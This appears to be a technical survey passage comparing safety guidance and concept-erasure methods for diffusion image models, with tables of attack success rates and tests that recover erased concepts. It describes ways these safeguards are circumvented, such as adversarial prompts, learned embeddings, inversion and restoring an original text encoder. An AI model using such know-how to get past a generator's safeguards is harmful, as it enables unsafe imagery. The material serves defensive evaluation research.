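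SAFREE may have more trouble with newer image models. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, explain that CLIP's embeddings keep much of a prompt's meaning in the vectors for individual words. Models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 also use larger language encoders, which spread a sentence's meaning across all its vectors, so the unsafe part is harder to isolate.

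### When categories of harm conflict

SLD's default text combines several kinds of harm into a single prediction. *When Safety Collides* tests the effect of this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 500 prompts for sexual content and 500 for violence. The table gives the percentage of harmful images when the safeguard used the terms for only one category or for all of them.

| Terms in the safeguard | SLD, sexual prompts | SLD, violent prompts | SAFREE, sexual prompts | SAFREE, violent prompts |
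|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67 | 53 | 67 | 53 |
| Sexual | 3 | 26 | 33 | 35 |
| Violence | 59 | 6 | 69 | 22 |
| Hate | 72 | 35 | 73 | 41 |
| All categories | 49 | 14 | 63 | 27 |

SLD nearly eliminated sexual images when given only sexual terms, but almost half of the images were still harmful when it was given the full list. The full list did much better on the sexual prompts in I2P, perhaps because those prompts are milder and Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals.

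*When Safety Collides* attributes the loss to directions that partly cancel. The push away from violence changes the latent differently from the push away from nudity, and sometimes in opposite ways. Combining the pushes dilutes each one even when they don't oppose each other. If seven pushes of equal length were all at right angles to each other, their average would have a cosine similarity of 1/√7, or about 0.38, with each of them.

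The proposed remedy is to compute a separate direction for each category at every step and use only the one most closely aligned with the prompt's direction. At a guidance scale of 10, this lowered SLD's harmful rate from 27% to 13% on T2VSafetyBench, the benchmark that supplied the 1,000 prompts. On I2P the rate fell from 15% to 12%, and FID stayed about the same. The extra predictions could add a lot of computation, since seven categories would take nine passes per step unless the developer found a shortcut.

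The choice of words also matters a lot. When the researchers replaced SLD's terms with synonyms, its harmful rate on T2VSafetyBench fell from 25% to 15%. A developer should probably try several lists before concluding that a method is too weak, and should retest the old categories whenever new ones are added.

### Prototypes and examples

Even one category can be too broad for a single direction. Violence includes gunfights and riots as well as blood, and a push away from the word "violence" may affect some of these much more than others. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, replace the word with a set of prototypes, each of which represents one typical form of the concept. They build them in four stages:

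1. They write 400 prompts that contain the concept and pair each with a version that leaves it out but is otherwise the same.
2. They generate four images for each prompt and convert them to vectors with CLIP's image encoder.
3. They subtract the vectors of images without the concept from the vectors of images with it, and group the differences into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype.
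4. For each prototype they find an artificial prompt, made of learned vectors instead of words, whose CLIP embedding points in nearly the same direction.

For each request, the sampler picks the closest prototype and steers away from it. If no prototype is close enough, it uses ordinary guidance, so only requests that resemble the concept need the third pass.

On I2P, Cai and colleagues' detector flagged 36% of images without a safeguard, 8.8% with SAFREE and 5.2% with prototypes. These figures aren't comparable with those in the I2P table above, because Cai and colleagues used only one of Schramowski and colleagues' two detectors for this test. In the hate category, that detector alone flagged 21% of the unguarded images, while the pair flagged 40%.

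Kil and colleagues divide a concept by hand. The developer prepares a pack of unsafe words and example images, sorted into families such as "naked body" and "sexual acts", and gives each family a harmless alternative such as "clothed person". At each step the sampler computes the cosine between the direction of the prompt and the direction of the unsafe concept. Once this exceeds a threshold, the safeguard stays on for the rest of the process. Attention maps then show which parts of the image match which family, and the sampler steers those parts away from the unsafe examples and towards the alternative:

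e = e(guided) + k · Σ M · (e(alternative) − e(unsafe))

Here e(guided) is the result of ordinary guidance, M is a map of the regions that belong to a family, k is the strength, and the sum runs over the families. The example images help with metaphorical requests. A prompt about "a dark exchange in an alley" doesn't mention drugs, but the partly generated image may still resemble an example of a drug deal.

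Guiding generation toward a target should make the result more predictable than pushing it away from something, which leaves the endpoint open. It also takes more computation, because the method as written makes two extra predictions per step for each family once it is active. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also restricts safety guidance to the regions where it detects unsafe content.

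### When to push

SGF also uses unsafe examples. At each step, the sampler estimates the finished image and pushes it away from a set of unsafe references if it comes too close. SGF derives this push from the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of samples based on how similar their members are on average. The derivation covers several earlier methods of this kind and identifies a critical window, early in the process, when the push should be strong, because pushing for longer harms image quality.

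This seems to contradict SLD's warm-up, which leaves exactly those early steps unguided. Koulischer and colleagues' method also starts gently, because a very noisy image gives little indication of what it will show. These approaches differ partly because they have different aims. Guidance applied late preserves the composition, which is desirable if the only problem is blood on someone's shirt, but not if the whole scene is unsafe. SLD's own strongest preset has no warm-up. For adversarial prompts, which often ask for an entirely unsafe scene, the evidence favours acting early.

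### Models that need only a few steps

Negative prompts and SLD both need a prediction without the user's prompt. Some fast models don't make one because they are trained to reproduce the result of guidance in a single prediction per step. These models have no e(empty) for a negative prompt to replace and no guidance difference for SLD to correct. Hugging Face's pipeline ignores negative prompts when guidance is off, and in MindSpore Lab's port, SLD switches off too. A developer could add the missing predictions, but this would lose much of the speed, and the model may not respond to them as an ordinary diffusion model would.

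Fast models also leave few steps for correction. In an eight-step sampler, SLD's Medium preset would never become active, because its warm-up lasts ten steps, and Strong would act only on the last step. Shortening the warm-up doesn't solve the problem. Choi and Yoon explain that most sampling-time methods rely on the combined effect of many small corrections. With only four or eight steps, each correction is either too weak to remove the content or so strong that it damages the image.

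Their alternative, velocity editing, is for flow-matching models such as FLUX. These models treat an unfinished image as a mixture, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, where x₀ is the finished image, x₁ is pure noise, and t falls from 1 to 0 during generation. The network predicts the velocity v, an estimate of x₁ − x₀. Subtracting t · v from xₜ gives an estimate x̄ of the finished image at any step. A separate scorer, g, then estimates the probability that x̄ is unsafe, and the sampler adds the following term to the velocity:

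k · t/(1 − t) · ∇g(x̄)/(1 − g(x̄))

The gradient ∇g(x̄) is the direction in which the unsafe score rises fastest. The sampler subtracts the velocity as it moves from noise to image, so the image moves against the gradient. The factor 1/(1 − g) is about 1.1 when the scorer gives a 10% chance of unsafe content, and 10 when it gives 90%. The factor t/(1 − t) is 19 at t = 0.95 and 1 at the halfway point, so most of the correction comes early. This factor would be infinite at t = 1, so Choi and Yoon cap it. For an image that is clearly safe, the gradient is close to zero and the edit changes almost nothing.

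They tested the method on an eight-step version of FLUX and on a four-step model derived from FLUX with the MeanFlow technique. The figures are attack success rates on adversarial prompts.

| Model and safeguard | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, 8 steps, none | 64.6% | 66.5% | 82.4% |
| FLUX with SGF | 72.2% | 63.2% | 88.4% |
| FLUX with velocity editing | 26.6% | 5.2% | 42.8% |
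| MeanFlow, 4 steps, none | 70.9% | 41.7% | 80.8% |
| MeanFlow with SGF | 65.8% | 33.0% | 76.0% |
| MeanFlow with velocity editing | 15.2% | 7.5% | 49.6% |

SGF, which worked well with Stable Diffusion 1.4, did little here, even after Choi and Yoon retuned it for fewer steps. It appeared to make results worse on the first test, but the difference is about six of 79 images and could be chance. Velocity editing removed most of the nudity with almost no change in FID, but left roughly half of the violence. A method that steers towards a harmless alternative did better on violence with FLUX, at 17.6%, though Choi and Yoon say it steered too strongly at that setting and lost some of the prompt's meaning.

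When Choi and Yoon skipped the edit at the first step, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts with FLUX was 58% instead of 27%. One step in eight is a larger part of the process than one in 50, so this doesn't show that SLD's warm-up weakens protection as much.

Velocity editing needs no extra pass through the image model, but computing the scorer's gradient raised the time per image on FLUX from 0.95 to 2.16 seconds. Choi and Yoon avoid most of this delay by editing the velocity only when the prompt's CLIP embedding is similar enough to a list of unsafe words. This filter reduced the average time to 0.96 seconds. But it checks only the prompt, so it might miss prompts that lead to unsafe images without naming anything unsafe, which are common in I2P.

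The method also depends on the scorer. Choi and Yoon used different detectors for steering and for evaluation, so that exploiting one detector's mistakes wouldn't be enough to produce good results. A nudity scorer doesn't remove violence, and they had to train their own violence scorer because they found no comparable public one. Each new target needs either another scorer, which takes more computation, or a combined one, which may be less accurate on each target.

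## Erasing a concept from the weights

Unlike guidance during sampling, weight-level erasure changes the model once and usually adds no time per image. It also takes far less compute than retraining on filtered data. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took about 150,000 GPU-hours, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*.

### ESD: negative guidance as a training target

That paper's own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), stores negative guidance in the weights. The developer supplies only the name of the concept. The program keeps the original model frozen and trains a copy, repeating four steps:

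1. The copy generates a partly denoised image from the concept's name.
2. The frozen original predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt.
3. The program combines these predictions into a target, e(empty) − η · (e(concept) − e(empty)).
4. It adjusts the copy to reduce the squared difference between this target and the copy's own prediction for the concept.

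The factor η sets the strength of the erasure. If e(empty) is 0.10 and e(concept) is 0.30, then with η = 1 the target is −0.10. Ordinary guidance later amplifies the difference between this target and e(empty). If training hasn't changed e(empty), then at a guidance scale of 7.5 a prompt naming the concept gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (−0.10 − 0.10) = −1.40, where the original model would give 1.60. The sampler steers away from the concept without a negative prompt.

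ESD's target follows the negative-prompting rule that Koulischer and colleagues criticise, so ESD has the same bias towards images extremely unlike the concept.

The effect of erasure depends heavily on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the image network (the U-Net), while ESD-u trains all the other layers of the U-Net. Later papers sometimes get this wrong. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes ESD-u as training all the parameters.

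ESD-x suits artists' names, because it changes little unless the prompt contains the name. When 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image was by a particular artist, the unedited model's imitations averaged 3.21. ESD-x lowered this to 1.12, SLD to 2.00 and negative prompts to 2.22. Nudity needs the broader edit, ESD-u, because many I2P prompts lead to it without naming it. On the sexual prompts, detectors flagged 35% of the original model's images, compared with 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u, both with η = 3.

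Raising η from 1 to 10 removes slightly more of the concept but makes the model much worse at drawing other things. At η = 1, 3 and 10, ESD-u removed 83%, 88% and 92% of nudity, while a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the edited model's pictures fell by 7%, 14% and 34%.

The training prompt also matters. Replacing "nudity" with SLD's long list of unsafe terms lowered the flagged share of I2P's shocking category from 41% to 16%, while the sexual category stayed about the same (17% instead of 16%). Long lists hurt SLD more, though the test that showed this used harder prompts. *Beyond Text Prompts* has a language model write many descriptions of the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for a church. Each training step uses a random weighted average of their embeddings, so training also covers wordings between those on the list. The method also adds generated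 reference images to help the model distinguish the target from things that look like it.

### UCE: solving for new matrices

Cross-attention multiplies each text embedding c by one matrix to get a key and by another to get a value. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates replacements for both matrices directly, without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, choose the new matrix W that minimises

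Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

Here W₀ is the old matrix, E is the list of concepts to erase, P is the list to preserve, and vᵢ is the desired output for an erased concept. For an artist's name, vᵢ is the old output for a word such as "art". For nudity, it is the old output for the empty prompt. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = (Σ_E vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

A two-dimensional example shows how this edit affects similar concepts. The old matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The developer sends the target (1, 0) to zero and preserves (0, 1). The first bracket is then the diagonal matrix with entries 0 and 1, and the second is the identity, so W deletes the first coordinate. A neighbour at (0.8, 0.6), which is on neither list, becomes (0, 0.6), losing everything it shared with the target.

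Adding the neighbour to the preserve list helps only partly. The solution becomes

W = [0.32, 0.24; 0, 1]

with a semicolon between the rows. The neighbour now maps to (0.40, 0.60), which restores half of what it had lost, but the target maps to (0.32, 0) instead of zero. In two dimensions no matrix can satisfy all three demands, so least squares spreads the error among them. Stable Diffusion's text embeddings have 768 dimensions, which leaves more room, but the conflict returns when the lists are long or the concepts are close.

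The inverse in the formula exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole space. Gandikota and colleagues therefore also preserve every basis direction, and implementations give these directions a weight λ. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that this term also helps protect other concepts. The term also weakens the erasure. With λ = 0.5, the value used in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), the target in the first example would map to (0.33, 0). Real embeddings are much longer than 1, so the same λ leaves far less of the target in practice.

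UCE works very well on objects that are easy to tell apart, such as churches and golf balls. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten of them one at a time without a preserve list. A classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78% to 2.6% on average, and accuracy on the other nine stayed at about 80%. With ESD-u, accuracy was 12.6% on the erased object and 63% on the others. ESD-u removed more nudity than UCE, 64% compared with 49%. UCE edits only the cross-attention layers, so it has the same weakness as ESD-x with prompts that don't name the target.

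When many concepts are erased at once, image quality depends heavily on how many others are preserved. Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists while preserving 900, and FID on everyday captions rose only from 14.5 to 15.1. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, also erased 100 artists with UCE but got an FID of 78. They describe a similar collapse when erasing celebrities with only 100 others preserved, so a short preserve list is the likely cause. A long preserve list isn't always enough, though, since Gandikota and colleagues' FID rose to 72 when they erased 500 artists and preserved 500.

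### MACE: images, masks and many concepts

Lu and colleagues designed MACE to erase up to 100 concepts at once. Unlike UCE, MACE addresses the information about a target concept that other words in the prompt carry. Their embeddings contain this information because the text encoder lets words influence each other. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

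MACE therefore starts with a least-squares edit like UCE's, but applies it to the words around the target. In "a photo of an airplane", for example, it maps the key for "photo" to the key that "photo" would have in "a photo of the sky". It does the same for the values. This step leaves the target phrase itself unchanged.

The next stage uses images. The original model generates eight pictures of each target, and a segmentation tool marks where the target appears. MACE then trains a small adapter for each concept, a LoRA module, which changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two much smaller matrices. Training reduces the attention that the marked region pays to the target's name:

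minimise Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

A is the attention map for a word of the target phrase, M is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The sum covers the words of the phrase and the network's layers.

Most of this training uses images with little noise left. In the early steps, a portrait of Bill Clinton could still become one of Bill Murray, so changing those steps would affect both men. Finally, MACE merges the adapters by solving another least-squares problem to find a single matrix that reproduces each adapter's output for its own concept as closely as possible.

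Lu and colleagues tested what each stage contributes by erasing 100 celebrities from the model. They then checked whether a face detector recognised the celebrities in generated images of those 100 and of 100 others they wanted the model to keep.

| Version | Recognition of erased celebrities | Recognition of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96% | 94% |
| Least-squares edit only | 68% | 85% |
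| With adapters, averaged | 0.1% | 32% |
| With adapters, merged by least squares | 19% | 62% |
| The same, trained mostly on low-noise images | 4% | 85% |

Averaging the adapters erased the targets almost perfectly but ruined most of the other faces. The choice of training steps made the largest difference once the adapters were merged properly. Lu and colleagues found that this choice matters less when erasing only a few concepts, or concepts whose names share no words.

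MACE's advantage on nudity was small. With "a person wearing clothes" as the replacement, it cut the number of body parts detected in I2P images from 743 to 111, compared with 123 for ESD-u and 182 for UCE. A developer who wants to erase only one concept may not gain much from MACE's added complexity.

### Training the text encoder

ESD, UCE and MACE edit the model using prompts that name the target concept fairly directly. AdvUnlearn, introduced in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also trains against adversarial prompts. It repeatedly searches for a slightly altered prompt that makes the edited model behave like the original, then trains the model to suppress the concept for that prompt too.

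Applying this directly to ESD lowered the success rate of one attack from 73% to 43%, but FID rose from 18.2 to 26.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a retain set of harmless prompts to the loss:

loss = ESD loss on the adversarial prompt + γ · average of ‖e(new) − e(original)‖² over harmless prompts

A larger γ protects ordinary images more but leaves less freedom to erase the concept. Training the text encoder instead of the U-Net gave more robustness and less damage. Other diffusion models can also use the same edited encoder.

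Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), from 2026, gets similar robustness without searching for adversarial prompts. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, had a language model write 50 explicit prompts and five harmless counterparts for each. A typical pair might differ only in whether a woman in a garden is topless or wears a summer dress. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell from the embedding of a single word which kind of prompt it came from. The text encoder learns to fool it. The encoder's loss is

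λ_adv · (discriminator's success on explicit prompts) + λ_pres · (change in the harmless embeddings)

If the discriminator can't distinguish the embeddings of explicit prompts from those of harmless ones, neither can the image network. Farashah and colleagues turn this into a bound. The share of explicit prompts that produce explicit images is at most the share for harmless prompts plus g, where g is the largest gap any suitable classifier could have between the rates at which it flags the two kinds of embedding. If harmless prompts produced nudity 1% of the time and g were 5 percentage points, explicit prompts would produce it at most 6% of the time. The bound covers prompts like those in the training pairs but not adversarial prompts, so robustness to those has to be tested.

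Farashah and colleagues tested the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack success rates are averages over three collections of adversarial prompts for nudity.

| Method | Attack success rate | CLIP score, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 31.45 |
| UCE | 43.4% | 31.28 |
| ESD | 32.6% | 30.55 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 29.17 |
| TEA | 1.1% | 30.72 |

TEA is only negligibly more robust than AdvUnlearn, which did better on one of the three collections. But it is faster and more faithful to harmless prompts, losing about a third as much of the original CLIP score as AdvUnlearn did. TEA's inventors ran these tests, but the gap between the text-encoder methods and the others is so large that tuning alone probably doesn't explain it.

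Erasure resists attacks better when the training covers every word of the prompt. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that named the concept, attack success on the MMA-Diffusion prompts rose from 1.2% to 28%. The concept survived in the surrounding words, as it did in Lu and colleagues' puppy example. The balance between the loss terms matters less, unless protection is weighted too heavily. Doubling λ_pres raised attack success on the same prompts to 11%.

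TEA also works on newer models. It lowered the average attack success rate from 43% to 7.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Farashah and colleagues then put encoders trained for that model into FLUX.1-dev without further training, which lowered its rate from 66% to 25%.

### DUO: preferring safe images

Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), which Yong-Hyun Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model on pairs of images instead of on prompts. Each pair has an unsafe picture and a safe version that is otherwise similar, so the model can learn what to unlearn and what to keep. A developer can make the safe version by adding noise to the unsafe one and denoising it with a harmless prompt.

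DUO uses preference optimisation, a technique that trains a model to favour one of two outputs. For each picture, the program measures how much better the edited network predicts the noise than the original does. Let m be this improvement for the safe picture minus the improvement for the unsafe one. Leaving out constants, the loss is

−log σ(β · m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss falls as the network gets better at the safe picture and worse at the unsafe one. The setting β controls how far the network moves from the original. Training weights each pair by σ(−βm), which starts at 0.5. When m reaches 0.01, this weight has fallen to 0.007 if β is 500, but only to 0.27 if β is 100. A higher β therefore stops training earlier, which reduces the risk of damage to the model but removes less of the concept. DUO adds a separate penalty for changing outputs that should stay the same.

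### Data, training and settings

The methods ask for quite different things from a developer.

| Method | Data | Weights changed | Training | Decisive settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | The concept's name | U-Net, either cross-attention or the rest | 1,000 steps with one image each | η and the choice of layers |
| UCE | Names to erase, replacements and names to preserve | Key and value matrices | None; the calculation takes under a minute | Preserve list and λ |
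| MACE | Target phrases, replacements, eight generated images per concept | Key and value matrices | 50 steps per concept, plus the least-squares edits | Which noise levels to train on |
| AdvUnlearn | The concept's name and a retain set | Text encoder | Slow, because it searches for adversarial prompts | γ |
| TEA | 250 pairs of prompts | Text encoder | Five seconds | λ_adv, λ_pres and which words to align |
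| DUO | Pairs of unsafe and safe images | U-Net | Fine-tuning on the pairs | β |

Researchers sometimes adjust a method's published settings. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* runs ESD-x for 200 steps instead of the published 1,000, with ten times the published learning rate.

Some of these methods may not work on newer image models. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) adapts ESD to flow-matching models by replacing noise predictions with velocities. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) finds that UCE fits any model with linear cross-attention projections, but that MACE depends on a denoising schedule. MACE therefore can't be used on autoregressive image models, which generate a picture piece by piece. For one such model, *SACE* (2026) had to replace UCE's exact solution with gradient descent. Methods that train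 the text encoder avoid most of these problems because they don't change the image network.

### Redirection and removal

An erasure method can change what a prompt produces (redirection) or reduce the network's ability to generate the concept (removal). After redirection, the words "Van Gogh" might produce generic art even though the network can still generate paintings in his style. Removal makes such paintings unlikely whatever the input.

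UCE redirects by design, since it gives the target's name the output of another phrase. AdvUnlearn's text-encoder version and TEA redirect by editing only the text encoder. They leave the image network's weights unchanged, so it can still draw everything it could before. Their results show that a safeguard can resist adversarial prompts very well without removing any ability. But someone who holds the weights can replace the edited text encoder with the original, which for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a public copy of CLIP. This is as easy as using one edited encoder in several models.

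The choice of replacement for an erased concept also matters. According to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to replace a concept with something completely unrelated, because its target specifies only what to avoid. For example, when Lu and colleagues used ESD to erase 100 celebrities, many requests for those people no longer produced a face. Naming a broader concept as the replacement gives more sensible pictures, but *All but One* found that the erasure can then affect related concepts too.

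*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) includes two methods that aim more directly at removal. Gradient ascent trains the network to get worse at predicting noise in images of the concept. The task-vector method first trains a copy to produce more of the concept, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction:

W(new) = W(old) − α · (W(trained copy) − W(old))

If training the copy raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, then α = 1 lowers the original weight to 0.44. Both methods can harm whatever else depends on the same weights. Gradient ascent is especially hard to control because the prediction error has no upper limit, so the developer has to decide when to stop. DUO also makes the network worse at unsafe images, but its updates shrink as m grows.

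ESD-u and MACE lie in between. ESD-u learns from a prompt that names the concept, but it changes layers that also act when the prompt doesn't mention it. MACE weakens the link between the name and the part of the picture where the concept would appear, which could leave much of the network's ability to draw the concept intact. Testing whether such an edit has removed anything requires probes that give the network something other than ordinary text.

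## Testing an erased model for leftovers and damage

An evaluator should test the same edited model both for traces of the erased concept and for damage to harmless abilities. Most studies that do this use Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Describing the concept instead of naming it

Many erasure methods work on the concept's name, so a first check is to ask for the concept without naming it. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) did this for 206 targets: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and the seven I2P categories. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, one of which describes a dog as a loyal companion with a wagging tail. Four native English speakers read a sample of the descriptions and picked the right concept out of five more than 90% of the time.

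With MACE, 98.6% of images were free of the erased object when the prompt named it, but only 70.5% when the prompt was a long description. The real drop in erasure is larger, because even the unedited model failed to draw the object in 5.7% of images from names and 23.2% of images from long descriptions. The erasure proportion corrects for these failures.

| Method | Object appears, named | Object appears, described | Erasure proportion, named | Erasure proportion, described |
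|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 76.8% | – | – |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 89% | 50% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 82% | 66% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 99% | 62% |

MACE is the best of the three when the prompt names the object, and UCE is the best when the prompt describes it. The test is nearly useless for celebrities because the unedited model failed to produce the right person from 92.5% of the long descriptions. An edited model would therefore get a high score even if the edit had done nothing.

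The drop is steeper for unsafe content. When prompts named the unsafe content, ESD removed 63% of the unsafe images and MACE removed 65%. With long descriptions, ESD removed 26% and MACE removed 12%. Some of the images still flagged as unsafe may be false alarms, since Wei and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep these descriptions "fully safe" and one of their detectors was Q16. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence from I2P that people often get unsafe images without asking for them by name.

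### Searching for an input that brings the concept back

A stricter test is to search for inputs that restore the concept. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) erased ten kinds of animal and vehicle with ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased concept.

| Input | No erasure | ESD | UCE | Receler |
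|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 96.1 | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 95.0 | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | – | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | – | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |

Receler's training against adversarial prompts clearly helped overall, but cars still appeared in 51% of its images with ordinary prompts and 79% with adversarial ones. The other nine concepts appeared in about 8% of images on average with adversarial prompts. Weng and colleagues suggest that cars are harder to suppress because they vary so much in appearance.

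The last two rows use textual inversion, which people normally use to personalise a model. An optimiser adjusts the vector for an invented word until the model reproduces a set of sample pictures. The search is much more effective on the erased model than on the original, but it requires the erased model's weights, so it matters mainly for open-weight releases.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* combines tests of this kind with a test of whether the model retains other concepts. It evaluates seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. The methods include RECE, which repeats a UCE-style edit on embeddings that still bring the concept back, and STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against them. The first three columns give the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, and the last gives the classifier's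 accuracy on other concepts.

| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, adversarial prompt | Erased concept, learned embedding | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
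| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

The classifier recognised the concept in 78% of the unedited model's images, so UCE did almost no harm to other concepts. However, a learned embedding restored the erased concept almost completely. STEREO kept recovery to 6.3%, but the model lost about a third of its ability to draw other concepts. No method in the table has both low recovery and high retention.

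RECE's results show the danger of testing with only one attack. Against adversarial prompts, RECE looks nearly as robust as gradient ascent, but a learned embedding brings the concept back in most images.

These figures depend on the training settings. The study trained ESD for 200 steps instead of the published 1,000, and gradient ascent for 60 steps, or 10 for two of the concepts. With longer training, both methods would probably have erased more strongly and caused more damage.

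A learned embedding also doesn't prove that the concept survived. People use textual inversion to get a model to draw things it has no word for, so the search might build a golf ball out of "round", "white" and "dimpled". A good control would run the same search for a concept that the original model never learned. If that search recovered far fewer images, most of the recovery in the table would have to come from knowledge left in the model.

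### Starting from part of a picture

The evaluator can also supply visual clues. In one test in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the image. The figures are again percentages of images in which the classifier recognised the erased concept.

| Method | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps |
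|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| RECE | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| ESD-x | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| ESD-u | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| Task vector | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| STEREO | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The composition of an image settles early, so the original model's steps may already have determined much of the result. But gradient ascent's 3.2% shows that ten steps aren't enough to guarantee a recognisable image, so the later steps of UCE and ESD must still be able to draw the concept. STEREO's rise from 3.2% to 21.2% suggests that it mainly prevents the concept from starting to form and is less able to stop it once it has begun.

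Image completion, or inpainting, gives a less clear answer. The evaluator covers the centre of a picture of the concept with a white square and asks the erased model to fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of images for every erasure method, against 78% for the unedited model. But the classifier was given the whole image, and the square covers only 19% of it, so it could often recognise the object from the part that was never hidden. CLIP scores for the filled area alone are more useful. They fell from 29.5 without erasure to between 22.7 (STEREO) and 26.9 (UCE), but without a score for plain background it's hard to tell how much of the concept remains. The task-vector model resisted learned embeddings well, yet it could still fill in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

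Another test runs the sampler backwards, from a finished picture to starting noise that would produce it. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found starting noise that makes erased models generate high-quality images of the erased concept. In Weng and colleagues' version, which used an empty prompt, the concept returned in 93% to 95% of images for all three methods.

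This is less serious than it sounds, because the starting noise carries information about the picture, and the model may be reconstructing an image rather than recalling a concept. With an empty prompt, e(prompt) − e(empty) is zero, so guidance has nothing to amplify, and an edit that works through the prompt has little chance to take effect.

The test is more informative when the original model computes the starting noise. In that setup, the concept returned in 57% of ESD's images, 79% of Receler's and 95% of UCE's. UCE apparently left the model almost unchanged for empty prompts, as expected of a method that only redirects words. This weakness matters for any service that lets users upload pictures for editing.

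Weng and colleagues propose a partial fix called IRECE. At one step during sampling, it uses attention maps to find the region where the erased concept is forming and replaces that region with fresh noise. With an empty prompt and noise computed on the erased model, IRECE lowered the concept's return rate from 93% to 35% for ESD, from 95% to 54% for UCE and from 94% to 42% for Receler. Because it runs during sampling, IRECE is mainly useful in a closed service.

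*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* also tests adding extra random noise at every step, which can move the image off the path the edit steers it along. The concept came back in 31% of cases for ESD-x, 28% for ESD-u and 22% for UCE, but in only 3% for gradient ascent and 1% for STEREO. But for each prompt, the test made 24 images and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. ESD-u fails on 1% of ordinary prompts. If failures were independent, 24 ordinary images would include at least one failure 21% of the time, so much of ESD-u's 28% could come from the number of attempts. A fair comparison would give the ordinary sampler 24 attempts per prompt too.

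The final version of the study, on its project page, adds a test in which a classifier steers each step towards the erased concept. This test revealed traces of the concept in models that had resisted the other tests. Because the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, it may have supplied some of the recovered detail.

### Damage to similar concepts

Erasing one concept tends to harm similar concepts most. After erasing an object with MACE, Wei and colleagues found that the model still drew 91.6% of randomly chosen other objects but only 79.4% of similar ones. The unedited model scored about 94% on both, so testing only random objects would have shown a loss of about 3 percentage points instead of the 15 for similar objects. ESD scored 87.8% on random objects and 74.6% on similar ones, and UCE scored 93.4% and 86.0%. For example, erasing bicycles also made motorcycles worse.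 After apples were erased, some models responded to requests for an orange with orange-coloured pictures that lacked the fruit's features.

Art styles were more fragile. The unedited model reproduced 67.5% of randomly chosen styles. This fell to 31.3% after ESD and 39.7% after UCE, but only to 62.4% after MACE. Removing one painter's style with ESD may therefore damage the styles of many unrelated painters. Broad and narrow versions of a concept need checking too. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests hierarchies such as vehicle, car and red car.

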